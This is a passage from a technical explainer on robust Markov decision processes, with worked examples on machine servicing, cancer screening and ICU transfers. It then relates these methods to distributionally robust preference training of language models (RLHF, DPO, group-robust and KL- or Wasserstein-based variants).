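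All three numbers depend on the radius, so the owner should plot them against it. The table lists them for the machine at different radii, where 100% means the original breakdown probability ranges of 0 to 0.2 for running and 0 to 0.04 for servicing. The averages assume that every probability in the range is equally likely.

| Share of the full range | Worst case, run | Worst case, service | Gain from servicing | Average, run | Average, service |
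|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.2 | 75.0 | −0.2 | 75.2 | 75.0 |
| 25% | 69.7 | 73.8 | 4.2 | 75.3 | 75.1 |
| 50% | 64.3 | 72.6 | 8.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| 100% | 54.2 | 70.3 | 16.0 | 75.9 | 75.1 |

Servicing becomes the robust choice once the radius reaches about 1% of its full range. Beyond that, the price stays at 0.2 while the gain keeps growing, so the owner doesn't need to know the right radius precisely. If the recommendation changed only at 80% of the range, the owner would need a good reason to choose a radius that large.

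Choosing for the best average, as domain randomisation does, favours running at every radius. But over the worst tenth of each range, running averages only 56.2, compared with 70.7 for servicing.

The robust value can also show that an uncertainty set is too large to be useful. In Behzadian and colleagues' inventory problem, for example, every guaranteed return was at least 90% below the best nominal return.

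### When the ordinary choice survives

Sometimes the policy that looks best under the nominal model still looks best in its worst case, so there is no need to compute a robust one. Goh, Bayati and colleagues, in *Data Uncertainty in Markov Chains*, found this when they compared the cost of two ways to screen for colorectal cancer: a yearly stool test, the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), and a colonoscopy every ten years. Their model follows people from age 50 to at most 100 and has more than 15,000 states, because it tracks each person's screening history as well as their health.

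The evidence on FIT was thin, with four estimates of how often it detects a large polyp ranging from 20% to 67%. Goh and colleagues used the published 95% confidence intervals as ranges, gave equal weight to studies that measured the same quantity, and computed the best and worst case for each strategy. The table gives nominal results with these extremes in brackets. Years and costs are discounted at 3% a year.

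| | Yearly FIT | Colonoscopy every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining life expectancy, years | 19.150 (19.142–19.153) | 19.143 (19.140–19.145) |
| Total cost per person | \$2,324 (2,043–2,621) | \$3,875 (3,833–3,926) |
| Cost per expected year of life | \$122 (107–137) | \$202 (200–205) |
| Localised cancers diagnosed per 100,000 people | 1,559 (1,270–1,896) | 1,002 (938–1,062) |

FIT in its worst case still costs less than colonoscopy in its best case. The ranges for life expectancy overlap, so the analysis doesn't show which strategy is better for survival. Colonoscopy leads to fewer localised cancers across the whole range, because it finds more polyps before they turn into cancer.

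The model assumed that repeated FIT tests miss a growth independently, but some growths may escape the test every time, and the uncertainty set didn't account for this. Goh and colleagues therefore varied the share of growths that repeated testing can't detect. Even at 100%, FIT's worst case was about \$172 per expected year of life, below colonoscopy's best case of \$200.

They also widened the ranges so that all of the model's uncertain parameters, up to 30,000 of them, would fall within their ranges at once with at least 95% probability. FIT then remained cheaper as long as the undetectable share was no more than about 0.7. The only study they cite on this share suggests 0.74 for large polyps, which is slightly above the limit for this stronger result.

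### When the recommendation changes

Patients who deteriorate suddenly on an ordinary ward often die, so a hospital may want to move the sickest to intensive care before that happens, but beds are scarce. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) studies this decision using 174,632 hospitalisations from 21 hospitals in Northern California. Each patient receives a risk score from 1 to 10 every six hours, and a threshold policy transfers everyone at or above a given score. In the data, 48% of patients who deteriorated suddenly on the ward died, compared with 0.09% of those transferred early.

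They built three uncertainty sets from 95% confidence intervals for the 130 transition probabilities. One was sa-rectangular, and the other two were factor sets, in which eight common distributions generate the transitions for all ten scores. The tighter factor set limited every entry to the smallest margin found for any score. Most margins were between about 0.0001 and 0.001.

The best nominal threshold was 6, and the best robust threshold was 5 for all three sets. The robust policy would transfer about 27% of patients early instead of 10%. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the robust threshold is never above the nominal one. This is because the adversary can make staying on the ward worse, while the model treats the reward for an early transfer as known. A robust policy tends to favour the action with the least uncertainty in the model, so it's worth checking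 whether that action is in fact the best understood.

The thresholds also depend heavily on the chosen rewards, so Grand-Clément and colleagues used the small model mainly to find bad transition kernels, which they then put into a simulation of the whole hospital. Mortality rose by 18% to 23% under the tighter factor set, depending on the threshold, and by 40% to 50% under the other two sets. Average length of stay rose by at most 5%.

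A conventional sensitivity analysis found much smaller changes in mortality. In 20 kernels drawn at random from the confidence intervals, mortality differed from the nominal figure by 3.8% on average and 8.8% at most. Random errors in 130 probabilities largely cancel out, whereas the adversary makes them all harmful. The random test is closer to what the hospital should expect if the errors are independent, but it may be far too optimistic if they share a cause, such as a change in the kind of patient admitted.

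Protecting the patient's reward against the worst case leads to more transfers, but protecting a limit on occupancy leads to fewer. Suppose the hospital's managers want the lowest mortality that keeps average intensive care occupancy at or below 72%. Under the nominal model they would choose threshold 5, but worst-case occupancy at that threshold is 74.0% in the tighter factor set. Raising the threshold to 6 lowers the worst case to 71.9%, with fewer transfers.

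### Looking at the worst-case kernel

A robust policy is overcautious if it depends on a transition kernel that nobody would believe, so the worst-case kernel is worth inspecting. In the hospital study's sa-rectangular set, this kernel put the probability of recovery at its lower limit and the probability of death at its upper limit for all ten scores at once. Under this kernel, lowering the threshold from 11 (no early transfers) to 8 reduced both mortality and occupancy, although more transfers normally fill more beds. Grand-Clément and colleagues thought the estimates for all ten scores were unlikely to be wrong in this way together, and preferred the factor sets.

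Those uncertainty sets need the same scrutiny. For threshold 5, the worst kernel in the tighter set had five of its 130 entries outside their confidence intervals, all by small amounts. The worst kernel in the looser set had 20 entries outside, and one was about five times as far from its estimate as its interval allowed. As written, the formula for the looser set also gives a radius that shrinks as the researchers simulate more kernels, even without new patients.

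The factor structure probably explains little of the milder results. Rewards in this model don't depend on the next state, so by the 2024 theorem of Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, linking the scores through common factors protects no better than a rectangular set with the same ranges. The tighter set did less damage because its ranges were narrower. The looser set had the same factor structure and raised mortality as much as the sa-rectangular set.

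Goyal and Grand-Clement had earlier measured how much factor sets reduce a robust policy's caution in two small models with given kernels. One models a machine with eight stages of wear and two repair states, and the other models the choice of drug dosage for a patient. They limited the error in any one probability to 0.05, 0.07 or 0.09 and compared a factor set with an s-rectangular set. The table shows each robust policy's loss under the nominal model and its gain in the worst case of its own set. The best nominal return is 100. The last column gives the two policies' average returns on 10,000 kernels with independent random errors.

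| Problem and error limit | Factor set: loss / gain | s-rectangular set: loss / gain | Average on random kernels: factor / s-rectangular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, 0.05 | 0 / 0 | 0.72 / 0.16 | 98.5 / 97.7 |
| Machine, 0.07 | 0 / 0 | 1.47 / 0.53 | 98.0 / 96.6 |
| Machine, 0.09 | 0 / 0 | 2.19 / 1.16 | 97.6 / 95.8 |
| Drug dosage, 0.05 | 0 / 0 | 8.52 / 6.34 | 82.1 / 74.5 |
| Drug dosage, 0.07 | 7.08 / 0.55 | 8.65 / 7.02 | 76.6 / 70.1 |
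| Drug dosage, 0.09 | 7.08 / 0.93 | 10.44 / 7.18 | 73.8 / 64.9 |

For the machine, the robust policy under the factor set was always the ordinary policy, which avoided a loss larger than the gain that would have come with it. The factor-set policy also did better on random kernels in all six cases. But for drug dosage at the two larger limits, it scored 7 points lower than the ordinary policy under the nominal model and less than 1 point higher in the worst case. Goyal and Grand-Clement didn't report how the ordinary policy does on random kernels in those two cases, so it isn't clear that the factor-set policy is better there.

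The comparison between the sets is also uneven because the actions in a state share one error budget in the s-rectangular set. The $L_1$ error for a single action can therefore be up to 41% larger than in the factor set for the machine, and up to 73% larger for drug dosage, so part of the extra caution comes from the s-rectangular set's size.

### Policies that tie in the worst case

Suppose a contractor offers to service the machine for the same price and guarantees a breakdown probability of exactly 0.04. When the owner services it, the probability is between 0 and 0.04. Both options have a robust value of 70.3, so a robust planner may return either. But the owner's servicing is never worse than the contractor's, and under the nominal model it is worth 75.0.

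Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, propose a rule for such ties. One policy *strictly dominates* another if it does at least as well under every permitted kernel and better under at least one. A *best-effort* policy is one that no other policy strictly dominates. They look for policies that are both best-effort and optimal in the worst case, and prove that at least one exists for every s-rectangular set. Their algorithm narrows down the candidates:

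1. Find all the policies with the best robust value.
2. If several remain, keep those with the highest return under the kernel most favourable to them.
3. If several still remain, compare how their values change between the worst and the best kernel. Keep those that rise fastest on leaving the worst kernel, and among them those that fall most slowly on moving back from the best.

If only one policy remains after the second step, no other policy strictly dominates it. A dominating policy would have to tie with it in the worst case and do at least as well in the best case, so it would have remained too. The same argument works with the nominal kernel in place of the most favourable one, a choice that may suit an owner who cares more about ordinary conditions than ideal ones.

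Ties are especially likely when the adversary is strong enough to make every choice useless. In an example from the paper, a process earns rewards only in its second state. One action reaches that state with an unknown probability between 0 and 0.5, and the other with twice that probability. The adversary sets the unknown probability to 0, so every policy has a robust value of 0. If it were 0.5 instead, with $\gamma=0.9$, the first action would be worth 4.5 and the second 6.2.

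Abate and colleagues tested the rule on grids where an agent sometimes slips and stays in place. Each move came in two versions, one with a fixed slipping probability and one with a range whose upper end was that probability. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing such models, largely chose whichever version came first in the input file. It chose the better version in 85% to 90% of states when that version came first, and in 21% to 23% when it came second. A second pass for the best case raised this to 100% every time. On a grid with 10,000 states, the second pass added about six seconds to a running time of roughly 50 seconds. In a separate implementation for s-rectangular sets, comparing rates of change also resolved every tie and added at most about 5% to the running time.

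The rule applies only to exact ties. If the contractor guaranteed 0.0399 instead of 0.04, the contractor's robust value would be about 0.02 higher, and the owner would have to accept the offer and lose 4.8 under the nominal model. Abate and colleagues say the next step is to study policies that are close to optimal in the worst case.

### Giving likelihood some weight

That example points to a more basic objection, that max-min planning ignores how likely each kernel is. Grand-Clément and colleagues reply that some of their worst kernels lie within the confidence intervals and are therefore as likely as the nominal one. But two values in the same interval can differ greatly in likelihood. If the machine broke down on 10% of the 185 days that gave the range of 0 to 0.2, that record would be nearly 900 times as probable under a breakdown probability of 0.1 as under 0.2. They argue more convincingly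 that a hospital should know how bad things could get, and that doctors can then decide which risks are acceptable.

A *soft-robust* objective gives both considerations a place:

$$(1-w)\times\text{average return}+w\times\text{worst-case return},$$

where $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. With the averages for the full range, the machine's owner should switch from running to servicing once $w$ exceeds about 5%. Hardly anyone who worries about the worst case at all would give it less weight than that.

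If we use the nominal return in place of the average, the weight on the worst case at which a robust policy matches the ordinary one is its loss divided by the sum of its loss and its gain. This weight is about 1% for the owner's machine. In Goyal and Grand-Clement's models, with an error limit of 0.09, it is 65% for the s-rectangular policy on machine repair, and on drug dosage it is 59% for the s-rectangular policy and 88% for the factor-set policy. Someone who cares equally about the nominal and worst-case returns would therefore prefer the ordinary policy in those last three cases.

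Another approach is to limit the adversary with an uncertainty budget. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes for Medical Treatment Decisions*, Zhang, Steimle and Denton add such a budget to a robust model and show that it controls the trade-off between mean and worst-case performance. They apply the model to the order and timing of drugs that control blood sugar in type 2 diabetes. Xu and Mannor had studied a similar trade-off in 2006 using a linear programme with an adjustable parameter.

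The soft-robust objective needs a probability for each plausible kernel, which max-min planning does not, and the result may depend on the probabilities chosen. It is also hard to optimise in general, because finding the best average return over kernels drawn once and then kept is already intractable. This difficulty matters less when there are few candidate policies. The hospital model has only eleven threshold policies, so one can compute the average and the worst case for each and see which threshold is best at each weight.

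## What carries over to training on human preferences

Developers who train a language model on people's judgements have a problem like the factory owner's. They collect preferences from one group of people, but the model's later users may have different preferences. This difference is called a *preference shift*. Several recent methods guard against it as a robust MDP does, by preparing for the worst case in an uncertainty set, but most of them have no uncertain transitions.

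### From comparisons to a policy

A language model is a policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ that gives a probability to every possible reply $y$ to a prompt $x$. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains it in three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example replies, which produces a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They then show people pairs of replies, record which one each person prefers, and fit a *reward model* $r(x,y)$ to these choices. Finally, they adjust the policy so that its replies score well under $r$.

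The second stage needs a link between scores and choices. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model* of 1952, in which the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\Pr(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

If 80% of judges prefer the first reply, its score is higher than the second's by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The probability depends only on this difference, so adding the same number to the score of every reply to a prompt doesn't change it. Developers fit the reward model by minimising the average of $-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$ over the records, where $y_w$ is the reply the judge preferred and $y_l$ is the other one.

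The last stage solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

(Here $\beta$ multiplies the penalty, whereas the earlier discussion of KL penalties used $1/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ now means a stronger penalty.) The solution is an exponential tilt of the reference policy towards high scores:

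$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference policy gives the two replies equal probability and $\beta=0.5$. The tilt turns the score gap of 1.39 into odds of 16 to 1, so the trained policy picks the first reply 94% of the time.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and coauthors introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. Solving the last equation for the score gives $r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both replies, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. One can therefore fit the policy to the comparisons directly, by minimising the average over the records of

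$$\ell=-\ln\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} .$$

The *margin* $m$ is the score gap that the policy implies. In the example, the average loss is lowest when the policy picks the first reply 94% of the time, so DPO finds the same policy as RLHF.

### The two problems part by part

When a language model writes one reply, the state is the text so far and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. The next state is the old text with that token added. *Agent-R1* (2025) notes that this transition is deterministic, so there is nothing to estimate. An uncertainty set around it would at most cover the case where the computer adds a different token from the one chosen. One can also treat the whole reply as a single action. *SeeUPO* (2026) points out that a task with one reply then becomes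 a *contextual bandit*, a decision problem with one step and no next state.

The uncertainty lies in which prompts arrive, who judges the replies and what those people prefer. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore put the uncertainty set around the distribution of the training records. Each record $z$ consists of a prompt, two replies and a label for the preferred one. The robust problem is

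$$\min_\theta\ \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. This is *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) applied to the DPO loss.

| Part | Robust MDP | Preference training on single replies |
|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | Next-state probabilities | Prompts, judges and preferences |
| Centre of the set | Estimated kernel | Distribution of the training records |
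| Adversary's aim | Lowest return | Highest expected loss |
| Inner problem | One for each state-action pair, at every update | One for all the records, under the current policy |
| Later consequences | Robust Bellman equation | None |
| What the guarantee covers | Return | Loss in predicting people's choices |

The max-min form carries over with the signs reversed, and so do the distances and their duals. For a KL ball of radius $\rho$, the worst-case loss is

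$$\min_{\lambda>0}\ \Big[\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_{z}\,e^{\ell(z)/\lambda}+\lambda\rho\Big],$$

with the expectation taken over the training records. The adversary multiplies each record's weight by a factor proportional to $e^{\ell(z)/\lambda}$, the same tilt as for next states, except that high losses now take the place of low values.

The limits of each distance also apply to preference training. The distributions in a KL ball around the preference data can't include a language that is missing from that data. Those in a Wasserstein ball can, but defining the ball requires a measure of distance between texts.

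The robust Bellman equation has no role here, because the loss has a single stage. A record in a preference dataset doesn't lead to another state, so only its loss matters to the adversary, which chooses a worst-case distribution of records instead of a worst-case transition kernel.

The last row of the table shows an important difference. For the machine's owner, the robust value is a lower bound on money. A low worst-case DPO loss shows only that the policy's margins still predict people's choices after a shift of the permitted size. Those choices are between replies collected before training, but users will see what the trained policy writes. Xu and colleagues treat this mismatch between the learned policy and the one that supplied the data as a separate form of shift.

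### One ball or a set for each prompt

Suppose a dataset has four equally common records. Two come from prompt A, with losses of 0.2 and 0.4, and two from prompt B, with losses of 1.0 and 2.0, so the mean loss is 0.9. A loss of 0.2 means the policy gave the judge's actual choice a probability of 82%, and a loss of 2.0 means 14%.

With a total variation radius of 0.25 for the joint distribution, the adversary moves a probability of 0.25 from the record with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. The mean loss rises by $0.25\times1.8$ to 1.35, and prompt B's share of the data rises from half to three quarters.

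Suppose instead that the developer knows from usage logs how often each prompt arrives and doubts only the judgements. The prompt frequencies then stay fixed, and the same radius applies within each prompt. The adversary can raise the mean for prompt A from 0.3 to 0.35 and for prompt B from 1.5 to 1.75, which brings the overall mean to only 1.05.

| What the adversary may change, with a radius of 0.25 | Worst-case mean loss |
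|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| The label of each record | 1.04 |
| The mix of records within each prompt | 1.05 |
| The frequencies of the two prompts | 1.20 |
| The joint distribution | 1.35 |
| Prompt frequencies and the mix within each prompt, each with its own radius | 1.40 |

The second row also fixes the pairs of replies and lets the adversary flip each label with a probability of up to 0.25. A flip raises a record's loss by its margin $m$. The adversary therefore flips labels only at prompt A, where the policy agrees with the judges. At prompt B the margins are negative, so a flip would lower the loss. Training against this label set discourages confident predictions, while the joint ball directs training towards the records that the policy gets wrong.

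Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, build an uncertainty set with separate radii that limit shifts in the prompt frequencies, the label probabilities for each prompt and pair of replies, and the proportions of different groups of users. They call the set rectangular because the adversary's choice of labels for one pair doesn't restrict its choice for another. The worst case can then be worked out in stages, as in the robust Bellman operator, by finding the worst labels for each pair and then the worst prompt frequencies given those labels.

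Independence also has the same drawback as in an MDP. In the last row of the table, the adversary uses both radii in full and does more harm than with the joint ball, because the two changes together amount to a total variation of 0.31.

The reasons for choosing such a set differ between robust MDPs and preference training. Without rectangularity, even evaluating a policy in a robust MDP can be NP-hard. A one-stage loss avoids this difficulty because sorting the records or searching over a single dual variable solves the joint problem. Independence across prompts is therefore an assumption about which shifts are plausible, and developers who disagree with it can drop it with little extra computation.

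Rectangularity also helps less with choosing a policy here. With a table of states, the owner can pick the best action in each state separately. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that improves its replies to prompt A may worsen those to prompt B. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives an exact robust solution for each prompt, but then has to approximate it because training changes the shared parameters and uses only a small sample of the possible replies.

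An uncertainty set can also cover units smaller than a whole reply. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) defines its sets over the losses of segments within a response. The method reweights those losses and does not change the transitions.

### Conversations and tools

Transitions become uncertain again when something other than the model adds to the text. In a conversation, the model's reply is the action, and the user's next message is part of the next state. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) treats multi-turn RLHF as an MDP whose transition kernel produces that message. When a model uses software tools, the next state includes the tool's output. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) contrasts the unknown and random transitions of such agents with the known transitions of models that solve mathematics problems.

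Developers often train conversational models against a second language model that plays the user. This simulated user is a nominal kernel, and it can be wrong. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, bound the effect on the return. Let $\delta_i$ be the average $L_1$ distance between the real and the simulated user's responses at turn $i$, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest reward per turn. Over $H$ turns, the real and simulated returns of a policy differ by at most

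$$R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i .$$

The factor $H-i$ appears because an error at one turn can affect every remaining turn. With $R_{\max}=1$ and an error of 0.02 at every turn, the bound nearly quadruples, from 1.1 for ten turns to 4.2 for twenty.

A robust MDP would use such an error as the radius of an uncertainty set around the simulated user. Wang and colleagues instead improve the nominal model by fine-tuning the simulator on real conversations. They then freeze it and train the policy against it, without accounting for the remaining error.

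That error can be large. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail service tasks, then compared them with 31 simulators. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task results and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start and adjusted to the agent's mistakes where real customers would object, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

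These results also show why an uncertainty set for users is hard to build. The index isn't a distance between kernels, so it can't serve as the set's radius. Counts don't help either, because the state is the whole conversation so far and hardly any conversation occurs twice. The simulators' errors also share a cause from turn to turn, since a simulator that is too cooperative is so at every turn. A rectangular adversary could make a customer stubborn at one turn and compliant at the next, but a real customer's temperament tends to persist, and a good agent would learn it from the first few messages.

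Tool failures are a simpler case. Suppose a task takes ten tool calls, each of which fails independently with probability 0.02, and one failure ruins the task. The agent succeeds 82% of the time, but only 35% of the time if the failure probability is really 0.1. If the agent retries each failed call once, it succeeds 99.6% of the time at the lower failure probability and 90% at the higher one. Retrying is the robust policy, unless failures come from an outage that makes the second attempt fail too.

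*AgentRobustBench* found that making the first tool call fail reduced accuracy by roughly 30% across its models. Its training left out such failures because a fixed dataset can't represent them. *Bench2Robust* (2026) includes them in training and distinguishes failures after which the agent should retry, use a different tool or give up. In both papers the designers choose the failures, and no adversary searches for the worst failure rate within a set.

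Very little work from 2025 or 2026 applies a robust MDP to either setting. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists distributionally robust learning among the classical remedies for wrong transitions, but for tool-using agents it recommends learned corrections to simulated tool results, tests with varied failure rates and learned models of the environment. *Loyal Agents* (2026) calls its training "adversarial", but the opponent is a fixed language model, so there is no inner minimisation.

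*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) is the closest in structure to a robust MDP. It models an adversarial user who can choose, in every state, any message within a fixed distance of a reference message. The choice in one state doesn't restrict the choice in another, so the uncertainty set is rectangular, although its radius measures changes to a message rather than to transition probabilities. *Robust Critics* (2026) also treats the conversation partner as the transition function, but represents uncertainty about the partner's intent with several weighted hypotheses.

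Some existing methods would work for conversations with little change. EWoK, for example, resamples from several next states at each step, and a simulated user can supply those states. But if the simulated user never objects to a mistake, resampling can't produce an objection, so the simulator would need calibrating first.

### What the KL term covers

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective already protects against some reward errors. Training with it is equivalent to training against an adversary that can lower the score of a single reply by at most $\beta\ln\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. At $\beta=0.5$, this limit is 6.9 for a reply that the reference policy gives one time in a million, so the penalty is a reasonable defence against strange replies that the reward model overrates.

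The limit is only 0.35 for a reply that the reference policy gives half the time. In the earlier example, 80% of the judges preferred the first of two replies. With the second reply's score set to 0, the trained policy has a penalised objective of 1.07, and its average score is at least that high under every reward change the penalty covers. If 80% of later users instead prefer the second reply, the first reply's score falls from 1.39 to −1.39, far more than the limit allows, but the policy still picks it 94% of the time. The policy's average score is then −1.30, worse than the reference policy's −0.69. A larger $\beta$ would reduce the loss, but only by keeping the policy closer to the reference.

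The penalty also ignores how well the data support each score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a correction for this. If the uncertainty about a reply's score is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, a pessimistic developer should replace the score with

$$\mu-\frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

At $\beta=0.5$, a reply whose score is known to be 1 keeps that score, while a reply with a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 drops to 0. The ordinary objective treats the two replies alike if the reference policy gives them equal probability.

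The penalty does not protect against changes in the prompts, because the objective averages both the score and the penalty over the training prompts. A type of request that makes up 1% of those prompts has a weight of 1% in training, even if it becomes half of all requests after release. In a conversation, the penalty restricts the model's messages but does not account for users who respond differently from the simulated ones.

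In DPO, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy appears only as the factor $\beta$ in the margin. If every judge who compared two replies chose the same one, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no value of $\beta$ stops the policy from moving further from the reference.

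## Distributionally robust preference methods and their results

A preference dataset may contain too few records from one group of users, come from judges who differ from the later users, or include wrong labels. Researchers have adapted RLHF and DPO to each of these problems, mostly by changing how much each record counts in training. Papers use the term "distributionally robust" both for methods that handle an unknown distribution shift by giving extra weight to records the policy predicts badly, and for a well-known method that handles wrong labels by giving those records less weight.

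### Known groups of users

Suppose each record states which group the judge belongs to, such as a country. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train the policy to lower the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_g\ L_g(\pi)\;=\;\min_\pi\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\pi).$$

Here $L_g$ is the average DPO loss on the records of group $g$, and the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The adversary can choose any mixture of the groups but can't change the data within a group. (The method's abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated and better-known algorithm.)

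Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a record at random from the whole dataset, and note its group $g$ and its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply $\alpha_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell N/N_g}$, where $N_g$ of the $N$ records belong to the group and $\eta$ is a step size. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the record's loss, multiplied by $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for small groups being sampled less often. Suppose two groups of equal size have losses of 0.3 and 1.2, and $\eta=0.1$. After ten records from each, the second group's weight would rise from 0.5 to 0.86 if the losses stayed the same. In practice, training on the second group lowers its loss, and its weight stops rising. After $T$ steps, the expected gap between the worst-group loss and its best possible value is of order $1/\sqrt T$. The proof requires a convex loss, which holds if developers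 train only the last layer of the language model.

The prompt also includes the group's name, so the policy can answer the same question differently for different groups. All groups share the model's parameters, so lowering one group's loss can raise another's, which is why the weights matter. If the policy could learn each group's answers separately, ordinary training would find the same policy. After release, the prompt still has to include the user's group.

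A group's loss can be high because its members disagree with each other, even if training hasn't neglected the group. If they split 60 to 40 on every question, no policy can bring their average loss below 0.67, whereas the minimum for a group that splits 90 to 10 is 0.33. The adversary would keep its weight on the more divided group even after the policy fit that group as well as possible.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. They treated the most popular answer in a country as the preferred one and a random other answer as the rejected one, so the data did not represent minority preferences within a country. They trained Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, using the robust version of IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger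 one. Over five random seeds, robust IPO had a lower loss and a higher accuracy in its worst country than ordinary IPO, and the gap between countries narrowed. The adversary put more weight on two countries whose answers the model had predicted worst before preference training.

A simpler remedy is to weight each record inversely to the size of its group. In simulations with two groups, this came closer to the robust method when the groups differed only in size, but it changed nothing when they were the same size but had different preferences. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

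### Groups that the data don't name

Many datasets don't record who the judges were. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove an impossibility result for aligning a model to diverse preferences with a single reward model, and fit several instead. They use expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between estimating which reward model explains which choices and refitting the models to those choices. The policy then solves

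$$\max_\pi\ \min_k\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r_k$ is the $k$-th reward model. Reinforcement learning therefore concentrates on whichever score is lowest. The idea comes from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, which judges an outcome by how the worst-off person fares.

Suppose 80% of users give one reply a score of 1 and another a score of 0, and the remaining 20% do the opposite. Without the KL penalty, the max-min policy chooses each reply with probability 0.5, so both groups get an average score of 0.5. Always giving the first reply would raise the average over all users to 0.8, but the minority would get 0. If both groups give a third reply a score of 0.6, the max-min policy always chooses that one.

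This calculation assumes that the two groups' scores are comparable, which preference data can't establish. Adding 1 to both of the minority's scores would leave all its predicted choices unchanged, but the max-min policy would then always give the first reply. Developers therefore have to choose a common scale by convention. Ramesh and colleagues' group method doesn't need this convention, because constants added to a group's scores cancel in the DPO loss.

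Chakraborty and colleagues tested their approach on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B and report that it works when preferences are diverse. *MPO* (2025) argues that balancing competing rewards makes this training unstable, and that fitting several reward models and running reinforcement learning on them takes a lot of computation. It proposes a way to combine preferences with less computation.

### Unknown preference shift

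Xu and colleagues assume no groups. Their methods, KLDPO and WDPO, use a KL ball and a Wasserstein ball, respectively, around the whole set of training records.

For KLDPO, the worst-case distribution is the exponential tilt already familiar from robust MDPs. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the DPO loss $\ell_i$ of every record under the current policy.
2. Give each record a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a temperature.
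3. Take a gradient step on the weighted average loss.

Suppose three records have losses of 0.2, 0.7 and 2.0. At $\tau=1$, the exponentials are 1.22, 2.01 and 7.39, so the weights are 0.11, 0.19 and 0.70. Reweighting raises the average loss from 0.97 to 1.55, the worst case within a KL radius of 0.28.

The exact method would adjust $\tau$ at every step to keep the radius constant, but KLDPO fixes $\tau$ in advance, so the radius changes during training. If the three losses moved to 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, the same temperature would correspond to a radius of only 0.03. The temperatures in the main experiments were much lower, between 0.005 and 0.1. At 0.005, a record gets 7.4 times the weight of another if its loss is 0.01 higher. At that temperature, the algorithm as written trains almost entirely on the few records that the policy predicts worst.

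WDPO replaces the worst case over the Wasserstein ball with a penalty:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i+\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert\nabla_{z}\ell_i\rVert^2}.$$

The gradient is with respect to the record $z$, so the penalty is large if slight changes in the data would change the loss a lot. At each step, the developer computes both terms and adjusts the policy's parameters to lower their sum. The theorem behind this replacement applies when the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of records $n$ grows. That suits sampling error, but for a fixed preference shift the penalty is better seen as a plausible substitute for the worst case.

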